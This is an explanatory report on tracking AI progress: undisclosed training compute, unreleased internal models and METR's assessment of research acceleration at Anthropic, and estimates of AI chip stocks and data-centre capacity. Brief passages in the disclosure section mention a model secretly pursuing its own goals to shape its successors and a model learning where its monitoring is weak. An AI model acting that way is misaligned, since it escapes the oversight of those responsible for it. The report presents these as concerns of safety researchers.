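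Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed the compute used in the final training run. Neither has a model on Epoch AI's list of 33. Wan and colleagues found that developers disclosed the least about compute for the models that probably took the most.

A figure for the final pre-training run can leave out most of the cost of developing a model. IBM disclosed an estimated cost of $10 million for its Granite 3 8B model, of which the final pre-training run accounted for $2 million. The rest was $4 million for processing data, $2 million for searching for good training settings, and $2 million for further training and experiments afterwards.

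### Why developers withhold the numbers

Google told Wan and colleagues that FLOP figures and parameter counts could give competitors an idea of its approach. It added that these figures, combined with details of the architecture and training data, could help "bad actors" reverse-engineer the model and find security weaknesses. Anthropic's scored report describes the undisclosed information as proprietary and cites competitive advantage and intellectual property. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits against several developers are another reason for silence about training data.

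The competitive argument has some force, because a rival that knows a model's compute and test scores can work out how efficient the developer's methods are. The security argument is weaker for compute alone, because Google's explanation depends on combining several disclosures. A total rounded to the nearest power of ten would reveal little about a model's design but would still be more precise than many of Epoch AI's estimates. Developers could also report exact figures to regulators in confidence, but this would not help public trackers.

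### What a count above 10²⁵ FLOP still shows

Training a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is expensive, so a list of such models is a reasonable guide to who could afford large training runs, but a worse guide to who has strong AI.

The number of models above a fixed threshold can rise quickly without any new developers. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected that the number of notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP would grow from about ten at the start of 2026 to around 30 a year later and over 200 by the start of 2030. Its two alternative scenarios gave about 10 and 80 for the start of 2027. Much of the growth could come from the same few companies releasing successive models. Models such as GPT-4 also stay on the list after better ones overtake them.

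Better algorithms cause the opposite error, because they can let strong models fall below the threshold. Epoch AI cites estimates that algorithmic progress multiplies what developers can achieve with a given amount of compute by 1.8 to 5.3 each year. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. After three years of progress at those rates, a model of similar ability would need between 1.4 × 10²³ and 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Both figures are below the EU threshold, and many more organisations could train a model with the lower amount.

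The database is also less complete at those lower levels. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably taken more than 10²³ FLOP to train, but only 84 of them were notable and had a specific compute estimate. As a given level of ability takes less compute to reach, more of the models with that ability will fall in the range where the count of notable models leaves out most models.

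Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, has a similar effect. Suppose a developer uses 10²⁶ FLOP to train a large model, and someone else uses its answers to train a small one with 10²⁴. The small model may gain much of the large one's skill on some tasks, but its own training compute is only a hundredth as much. Epoch AI includes the compute of a pre-trained model that serves as a component of a new one, but not that of a model that only supplies training text. Outsiders often can't tell whether distillation took place, since only seven of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed which other models theirs depended on.

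The list of 33 models already shows the mismatch. It includes models from Aramco and Inflection but none from DeepSeek or Alibaba, although DeepSeek's R1 had come close to the best American models by early 2025. Epoch AI's projections would also count R1 and the model it builds on, DeepSeek-V3, as one model because they share a pre-training run. This makes sense for counting large training runs, but it leaves out the further training that turned V3 into a strong reasoning model.

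Raising the threshold as models grow would remove outdated models, but it would still leave out efficient developers such as DeepSeek. Epoch AI also labels models "frontier" by their rank in training compute at release, using the top ten in its overview and the top five in its documentation. A list of fixed length can't show whether the number of capable developers is growing.

A more direct method would be to use test scores to count the developers whose best model is no more than, say, six months behind the leader. Developers of the best open-weight models would qualify whatever their training compute, because those models are about four months behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also reports a lag of about four months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. This count would also be biased, because developers can train models to do well on popular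 tests, and it would leave out everyone who runs an open-weight model without having trained one.

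## Models used only inside the companies that built them

Counting capable developers by test scores is also limited because outsiders can only test models they have access to. AI companies also use internal models that they have not released to the public. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published results from such models since October 2026, and the first detailed outside estimate of how fast one company's internal models are improving came out in November.

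### What makes a model internal

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines a system as internally deployed if only the organisation that developed it can use it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as internally deployed if the company uses it for privileged tasks such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining its core infrastructure. Under this second definition, a model that anyone can buy counts if it also writes its developer's training code.

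The work-based definition suits a regulator because a public model can do more inside the company than outside it. For example, staff may give it far more computing power for each task. The access-based definition is more useful for a tracker of models, which already lists the public model even if its maintainers can't see how the developer uses it.

A model being tested before release is missing from public lists only temporarily. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Anthropic supplied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks and let METR use the model for ten business days. Mythos 5.1 was on a public list soon afterward. A restricted release, in which a company gives only selected customers access to a model, may last much longer.

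An unreleased model can count as internal under one definition but not another. In early November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. Its research system ran on a non-public Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). Because a company other than its developer was using the model, it was not internal by the access-based definition. It was still internal by the work-based definition if Anthropic's researchers also used it to build other models. A tracker of such models would have to record who has access separately from what the developer does with the model.

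### Why trackers of released models cannot list them

Epoch AI's database requires reliable documentation that a model exists, and outsiders usually have none for an internal model. An internal model would also fail most of the tests for notability. It gets no citations without a paper, it has fewer than a million monthly users because only the company's staff use it, and a record benchmark score doesn't count unless someone publishes it. A leading internal model would almost certainly pass the cost test, but outsiders can't estimate its cost unless they know about the model.

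There is now an exception in the appendix to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which lists four unreleased Anthropic models. 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Anthropic finished training one in 2022, Model 2 in July 2026, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. That is arguably enough for a database entry, although the entry would have a placeholder name and no training compute figure. If Anthropic later sold Model 4 under a product name, the tracker might count it twice.

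### What a hidden lead does to a chart

Suppose that the best internal model is always three months ahead of the best public one. A chart of public models then has the right slope but runs three months late:

public frontier at time t = internal frontier at time (t − lead)

The chart's slope misstates the pace of internal progress when the lead changes. If the lead grows from two months to five over a year, the chart shows only nine months of progress and understates the pace by a quarter. If companies hurry their releases and the lead shrinks from five months to two over a year, the chart shows fifteen months of progress and overstates the pace by a quarter. Nobody could distinguish either case from a real change of pace using released models alone.

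Internal models also make the true gaps larger than the ones trackers report. If the best internal models are three months ahead of the best public ones, then open-weight models, which lag the public frontier by four months, are about seven months behind the true frontier. Counting internal models would change the number of developers at the frontier less, because the companies known to have strong internal models also have strong public ones. But trackers would miss a company that built a strong model and released nothing.

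There is little public evidence on how large the lead is. 新智元 reports that Model 4 scored 178.6 on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined index of test results, compared with 174.5 for the public model Opus 5.5 and 172.5 for Mythos 5.1. The 4.1-point lead over Opus 5.5 would be about four months if the index rises one point a month, and about two months if it rises two points a month. The gap dates from October, and any stronger release since then would have narrowed it.

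Model 2 was still unreleased more than three months after Anthropic finished training it. This shows only how long a model can stay out of public view, since a company may withhold one because it has something better to sell.

Internal models can also change how progress appears over time. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that someone looking only at public Claude models could argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate. That argument is hard to defend once the newer internal models are included, because they continue the faster trend. Including them raises the estimated new rate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the old one. This increase is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate, so the internal models matter more as evidence that the faster pace has lasted.

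### What the companies have shown

Outsiders mostly learn about internal models from results companies choose to publish. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. Including the number of attempts makes the results much more informative than a list of successes alone.

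On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on results that an internal Claude model had found in lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack, and the others support the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). Experts can use papers like these to judge the model's best work in one field, but not to learn how large the model is, how many employees use it or how it compares with the public version on ordinary work.

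OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) comes closer to what a tracker needs, because it compares the same quantity at two dates. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing code that serves models. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. This median can't be used to calculate the company's total spending, because a few heavy users could account for much of it and OpenAI's costs are probably below its list prices.

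Productivity figures are even harder to interpret when they come from staff surveys. Anthropic reported that employees using its Mythos Preview model were on average four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions that figure and argues that a third party should ideally survey or interview the company's staff instead. Respondents to a survey that METR (2026) published in May reported a median threefold gain in speed from AI tools but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. The two gains may differ because the extra tasks people do with AI are worth less.

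### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR read both the redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR (2026) judged in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because the staff survey behind that conclusion was small and its questions were too coarse.

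The autumn investigation went much further. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees worked inside Anthropic and interviewed about 15 of its staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team saw data on each main stage of training and the compute it used, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

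*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR therefore relied on the company's records of how those models had performed. The records also included the date a model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, which no public tracker has. METR could use that date to place an unreleased model on the same timeline as the public ones.

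Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as they were between March 2024 and October 2025. The table gives the estimates that informed this judgement, along with related ones.

| Quantity | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Overall pace compared with the earlier period | About 2 times | 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised METR |
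| Growth of AECI scores, main analysis | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 times (95% interval) |
| Growth of AECI scores, other choices of analysis | None given | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Growth of scores with all developers' models included | 1.4 times | None given |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | About 80% | "Substantially uncertain" |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from choosing which models to include or from assumptions about how difficult the tasks are. Different assumptions about difficulty produce the wider range, and most of them fit the data about equally well. A value of 1.1, the bottom of that range, would mean almost no acceleration.

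METR offers two interpretations of the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. The benchmarks alone are therefore moderate evidence of a doubling. METR also drew on evidence that it could not publish.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. METR judges that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. If the contributions simply add up and AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in pace, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times the old pace without AI.

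A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the arithmetic. Cotra belongs to METR but did not work on the assessment. Progress comes from better methods as well as from more compute, so if compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that gives the two equal weight:

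rate of new methods ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays the same, doubling the rate requires four times the labour and tripling it requires nine times. Cotra then adjusts for new ideas becoming harder to find and arrives at about ten times.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. This figure's match with Cotra's estimate is weaker evidence than it looks, because staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack, METR treated the result as very loose evidence, and the square in Cotra's formula turns small errors in the first estimate into large ones in the last.

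### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR kept the right to disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

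Anthropic said the redacted information could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argued that the details are commercially sensitive. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had presented outside access as the alternative to publication, with evaluators seeing what the public can't and then sharing their reasoned conclusions.

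METR was also to examine how Anthropic divides its computing power between improving capabilities and working on safety, but Anthropic withdrew this part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises a company's redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

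### The August risk report

Outside access helped most clearly when METR could read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version's central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, though it said a factor above two was plausible. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97.

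The public wording was true of the central estimate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But someone who read only that version could have imagined a factor of 1.3, and would not have known that Anthropic thought the factor might have passed two. METR concluded that the report understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

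The factor of two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR used a different baseline, the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic sustained a faster rate than in that period before AI contributed much, the factor under its policy would be lower than METR's. In an amended share-offering filing on 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

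A self-report and an outside assessment can draw on the same records but emphasise different things. METR chose its own method, published the results that weakened its conclusion as well as those that supported it, and disclosed where it lacked evidence. It could not check whether the records were complete. A tracker would need to repeat the investigation, which would be hard because it took about half a year of one person's work and depended on an invitation.

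### The case for disclosure

Stix and colleagues note that the most advanced AI systems exist inside a company before they exist anywhere else. The company may benefit most from using such a system to automate the work of its own researchers, who are scarce and expensive. That would help the leading company pull further ahead, and it might then release fewer of its models so that competitors learn less. Stix and colleagues fear that a model secretly pursuing its own goals could influence the training of its successors, or that a company could gain enormous power before anyone outside noticed.

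The prediction that companies will hold models back remains uncertain. Anthropic published material on two new public models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, within about a month of each other in 2026, which suggests that the commercial reasons to release are still strong. But the argument for disclosure holds even if releases continue. It is enough for internal models to be a few months ahead of public ones, if models improve quickly during those months and help build the next generation.

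Apollo Research's proposals include tests for deceptive behaviour before internal use, rules on which staff may use a system, a board to oversee internal deployment, and emergency plans agreed with governments. Under another proposal, "targeted transparency", companies would share information about a system's capabilities, test results and safety measures with cleared staff and government agencies. Public trackers would gain little from this directly, because the people who received the information couldn't pass it on.

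Charnock and colleagues are more specific about what to disclose, and they want part of it to be public. They sort the information into four categories and answer the objections to each.

| Category | Example disclosures | Main objections | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; their share of the company's internal computing | Rivals learn of a new model early or speed up in response | Publish after a short delay or in rounded form; tell regulators the rest |
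| Usage | Types of task; how long models work without human steering | Reveals how the company works; may attract criticism | Publish only broad descriptions |
| Safety measures | Monitoring; attempts to defeat it | Shows attackers, or the model itself, where the weak points are | Keep details for trusted reviewers |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access | Exposes poor procedures; discourages companies from looking closely | Let reviewers keep their findings confidential |

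The security objection applies more strongly to some disclosures than to others. According to Charnock and colleagues, a company can usually describe safely how it trains a model to behave, but the safeguards that catch violations become easier to evade once someone knows how they work. Secrecy can also leave those safeguards weaker, because outsiders may find flaws that the company missed. A METR staff member who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security found several new vulnerabilities.

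The trade-secret objection is much stronger for methods than for a single score, because a rival that learns which methods worked can save months of experiments. Anthropic let METR publish Model 4's result on AECI but redacted the evidence on how the company makes progress, so it evidently considered the score less risky to publish.

Redaction can't fully address the worry that disclosure helps rivals. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that competitors may feel forced to copy a company that reports a large shift of computing power towards internal use, and propose sending such figures to regulators in confidence. But METR's public conclusion that Anthropic is progressing twice as fast could create the same pressure without revealing any technical details, because competitors will see whatever the public is told about how fast AI is advancing.

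Charnock and colleagues would have companies report whenever their internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days, an interval close to that of the confidential summaries that some American state laws already require. They give priority to four questions:

- How do internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models?
- What safety measures are in place?
- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how would it respond?
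- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

An answer to the question about capabilities would help trackers most, because it would show roughly how large the lead is. Charnock and colleagues also considered asking how many internal deployments are active and how long each has been running, which is where a count would start. They judged these figures less important than what the models do and how closely people watch them. That is probably right for assessing danger, but even if companies complied fully, trackers still wouldn't know how many internal models there are.

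They accept that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports, but they think companies have only weak incentives to mislead because a false statement would remain on record. The August risk report points to a subtler problem, which is that an accurate statement can still leave out a lot. Anthropic could defend every word of its public sentence, but an evaluator needed the private version to find out how much that sentence omitted.

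## The stock and location of AI chips

Trackers cover hardware better than they cover internal models because a company can train a model in secret, but the chips it has to buy or rent leave traces in sales accounts, power contracts and satellite images. Chip counts can still confuse readers because one chip belongs in several of them. Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, has the capacity of about 300,000 H100s. Nvidia sold the chips, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) owns them, and Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent the entire site, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That capacity therefore correctly appears under SpaceXAI in a ranking by owner and under Anthropic in a ranking by user.

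| What is counted | Main evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | Chip companies' revenue and prices | About 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025 |
| Chips a company owns | Customer shares, analysts' estimates, capital spending | Google: about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025 |
| Chips a developer uses | Power disclosures, financial filings, data on sites | OpenAI: 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 |
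| Chips at a site | Satellite images, permits, company statements | Colossus 2: 1.48 million H100e in late November 2026 |

### From revenue to chips

To estimate Nvidia's sales from its revenue, Epoch AI first splits each quarter's revenue from AI computing products among chip types, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors, and then applies an average price to each:

chips sold ≈ revenue × share from that type of chip ÷ average price

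In the quarter that ended in January 2025, for instance, Nvidia earned about $11 billion from Blackwell, then its newest generation of chips. Epoch AI estimates that a Blackwell chip in the most common type of system costs $33,000 to $42,000, so the revenue corresponds to about 260,000 to 330,000 chips.

Price is the less certain of the two inputs. Reported H100 prices range from about $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some are for the chip alone and others are for one-eighth of a complete server. In one breakdown, an eight-chip server cost 38% more than its chips alone. Nvidia sells both chips and servers, so dividing all of its revenue by the per-chip server price would undercount the chips, and dividing it by the price of the chip alone would overcount them. Epoch AI sets its price ranges wide enough to allow for this.

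Nvidia has provided one good check on Epoch AI's model. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million Blackwells, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Counting each Blackwell as 2.5 H100e, the model's total is about 10.7 million H100e, only 7% below the 11.5 million implied by Huang's figures. But the Hopper figure is not a fully independent test, because Epoch AI had adjusted its Hopper prices partly in light of Huang's numbers. The Blackwell figure is a better test, and the model's estimate is about 15% below it.

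The evidence for other chip designers is more varied. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI starts from Broadcom's AI revenue and estimates the chips' price from the cost of the parts plus a profit margin. Amazon has disclosed a volume for its Trainium2 chip, and China's Cambricon gives units sold in its annual report. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines outside analysts' estimates. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon, and the top of most of its 90% intervals is roughly twice the bottom.

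These figures add up to about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, which supports the inference that the AI Index's total of 17.1 million leaves out most of a quarter's sales.

Some of those chips were not yet running. Epoch AI calculates that the working stock at the end of 2025 was about 16 million H100e if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year, which favours the higher figure. But Nvidia may book a sale when it delivers chips to a server manufacturer, well before the cloud company receives them.

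### Who owns the chips

Nvidia doesn't publish what each customer buys, but it has said several times that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle using analysts' estimates, then compares the result with what the companies spend on buildings and equipment.

Because of that comparison, Epoch AI raised Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue from about 11%, analysts' estimate for 2024, to about 13% for 2025. At 11%, Nvidia's products would have taken up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending while Meta was expanding in AI. Epoch AI puts Microsoft's share at 21%, Amazon's and Google's at about 9% each, and Oracle's at 7 to 8%. Oracle's share has the least support, since Epoch AI found only one research firm's 2024 estimate of its purchases.

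Epoch AI estimates that Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity, more than any other owner. Google's purchases from Nvidia are fairly modest, but the estimate also includes the TPUs Google designs for itself. Meta owned the equivalent of about 2.3 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Both figures cover chips delivered, whether or not they were running.

"Owner" here means roughly the company that controls the chips. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, capacity that a laboratory rents counts as the cloud company's, and a data centre partly owned by outside investors may still appear under a technology company's name. Epoch AI puts chips it can't assign to a large company or to China under "Other", which includes smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, businesses that buy their own hardware, and national laboratories. It also includes many of the projects backed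 by governments outside the United States, which made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025.

The ranges for different owners can overlap even when one clearly has more chips, because much of the uncertainty is shared. For example, if Nvidia has sold between 7 and 15 million chips, of which Microsoft has 21% and Meta 13%, then Microsoft has 1.5 to 3.2 million and Meta has 0.9 to 2 million. These ranges overlap, but Microsoft has about 1.6 times as many chips as Meta whatever the total is.

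Until 15 April 2026, Epoch AI counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and again under "Other", because it had not properly subtracted them when calculating the remainder. This added about 1 million H100e, or 5%, to the world total. The error was too small to notice from the intervals, which are far wider. But the owners' chips should add up to the chips sold, and they did so after the correction.

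The extra 5% makes little difference to the world total, but it matters when studying how widely ownership has spread. The five big companies own about 71% of the total, which leaves about 5.8 million H100e for everyone else. An extra million would make their holdings look at least a sixth larger than they are.

### What five laboratories use

Who uses AI chips is harder to trace than who owns them because rental contracts are mostly private. OpenAI is the only leading laboratory that has disclosed its capacity in electrical power over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts that power into H100e and estimates the capacity of four other developers from power figures, financial filings, analysts' reports and data on individual sites.

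| Developer | H100e used, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The width of each interval depends largely on how the developer gets its chips. SpaceXAI has the narrowest because most of its capacity at the time was in two well-documented sites of its own. Google DeepMind has the widest, although its parent company's total is fairly well known. Google has said that about half of its machine learning capacity goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers but also runs Google's own Gemini models for businesses. The rest is split between DeepMind and products such as systems that choose ads, and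 outsiders can only guess at the proportions.

According to media reports, OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which allows a rough check on the figure for its computing capacity. That capacity grew from about 0.39 million to 1.74 million H100e during the year. If the average was halfway between the two, OpenAI had about 9.3 billion H100e-hours, at a cost of about $1.70 each. Epoch AI made a similar comparison using plausible rental prices and got a broadly similar capacity.

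The evidence on Anthropic is less consistent. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only a little over 40% of OpenAI's. Both figures can be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year. Anthropic had at least the roughly 500,000 H100e provided by one Amazon campus in Indiana.

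The central estimates for the five laboratories add up to 6.1 million H100e. That is 31% of all the capacity sold by then, 38% of the working stock if installation takes one quarter, and 51% if it takes two. Probably more than half of the world's working AI chips were therefore used outside these laboratories. Epoch AI suggests that they ran open-weight models, recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and scientific work, but it has no breakdown. Much of this capacity belongs to the same few companies. For example, Meta runs Instagram's feed algorithms on its own chips, but they aren't part of its frontier laboratory.

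These totals also leave out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Including them might raise OpenAI's figure by about 25%, to the top of its interval. OpenAI earns part of the revenue from those chips but doesn't control them, so neither including nor excluding them is clearly wrong.

### From a satellite image to a chip count

A tracker has to find a site before it can count the chips there. Epoch AI learns of most sites through news reports, company announcements, social media and other databases. For example, the *New York Times* alerted Epoch's researchers to Amazon data centres in Mississippi. The researchers searched satellite images of Madison County, found a large area of newly cleared land, and confirmed that the buildings on it matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

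Cooling units with large fans, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Dated images show when builders cleared the land, put on the roof and installed the cooling. Permits provide some of the information that images can't. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so the owner normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application gives the number of generators and their capacity. That capacity is often close to the most power the site can use, although at the largest sites it is increasingly often much lower.

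Cooling is useful evidence of a data centre's power use because almost all the electricity a server uses turns into heat. Epoch AI fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, so its staff can estimate a unit's capacity from its type, size and number of fans. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they saw seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The water flow listed in a permit implies about 212 MW.

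The model depends on identifying the equipment correctly. When Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's estimates were 77% to 118% of that figure. But Epoch AI had tuned the model on those same cases, so errors at new sites may be larger.

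The next step is to estimate IT power, the electricity that servers and networking equipment can draw, excluding cooling. The calculation then runs:

IT power = cooling per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × 1.74)

H100e = chips × chip's peak speed ÷ H100's peak speed

The 1.74 allows for processors, memory, networking and other equipment that the AI chips need around them. Take a site with 100 MW of IT power that uses Nvidia's B200 in its most common form. Nvidia rates each chip at 1,200 watts, and its peak speed is about 2.5 times that of an H100:

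100,000,000 ÷ (1,200 × 1.74) ≈ 48,000 chips

48,000 × 2.5 ≈ 120,000 H100e

Epoch AI finds that 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For this site, that means a range of 71 to 140 MW, or 34,000 to 67,000 chips (86,000 to 168,000 H100e).

The range also assumes that the chips are B200s. If the building held H100s, which draw 700 watts, the same 100 MW and overhead would give only 82,000 H100e. Confusing the two would cause an error about as large as the one in the power estimate. When the chip type is undisclosed, Epoch AI infers it from what the company was buying about one quarter before the building opened. It assumes B200s for a Microsoft building that opened by mid-2025. The site database thus relies on the owners dataset, which relies on the sales dataset, so a mistake about which chips Microsoft bought would affect all three.

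Several sources for one site can narrow the range. For the Stargate campus that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources with estimates of total power per building between 139 and 190 MW, and it settled on 147 MW.

### How much of the world's capacity the site data include

The site database had an estimated coverage of 46% in early December 2026, much higher than that of its predecessor, Epoch AI's now-retired database of GPU clusters. The older database listed more than 500 clusters but covered only 10 to 20% of the world total in March 2025. Its compilers found announced clusters by searching the web for terms such as "AI supercomputer", having a language model extract names from the articles, and looking up each cluster by hand.

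The newer database reaches about three times the coverage with 99 sites, because its compilers look for the largest sites and a few of those now hold so much capacity. According to Epoch AI's figures from late November, the five largest account for 4.4 of the 99 sites' 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. Adding sites now raises coverage more slowly. The database had 86 sites and 44% coverage in September, and the 13 sites added since then raised coverage by only two percentage points, partly because the world total also grew.

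These figures also allow a rough estimate of the world total in late 2026. The five largest sites average about 1.1 H100e per kilowatt of IT power. At that rate, all 99 sites would hold about 17 million H100e, and 46% coverage would imply about 37 million worldwide. The uncertainty in coverage alone (30% to 79%) gives a range of 22 to 57 million. If smaller sites have older chips, the true figure is probably below the middle of that range. The estimate also depends on the sales data, because Epoch AI used them to estimate coverage.

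The missing capacity could be spread across many sites. If it uses as much power per unit of computing as the capacity in the database, it amounts to about 18 gigawatts, or 184 sites of 100 MW each. Epoch AI acknowledges that its search may have missed many sites smaller than 100 MW. It also leaves some sites out on purpose, since it mostly limits the database to those that began operating in 2024 or later.

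Epoch AI's database also does not show how capacity is divided among countries. It tilts towards the United States, where permits are often online, so Epoch AI offsets this by accepting smaller sites in other countries. This makes the list more varied, but it also means that totals for the United States and other countries follow different inclusion rules and can't be compared directly.

### Counting cloud locations

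The owners dataset doesn't show where chips are, because an American company's chips may be in Malaysia. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* tries to show location for public clouds, from which anyone can rent, but it doesn't count government-funded computing facilities or private clusters.

*Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (Lehdonvirta et al., 2025) set out the original method, which was to count cloud regions, the areas in which a provider offers its services from one or more data centres. A pilot study in 2023 found 187 regions belonging to six providers in 39 economies. Thirteen OECD countries had regions with chips suitable for training advanced models, another four had chips suitable only for running them, and the other members had no AI chips in a public cloud.

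The OECD now counts availability zones, the units into which providers divide a region, and grades each zone by its best chip. The top grade covers everything from Nvidia's A100, first shipped in 2020, to the B300, first shipped in 2025.

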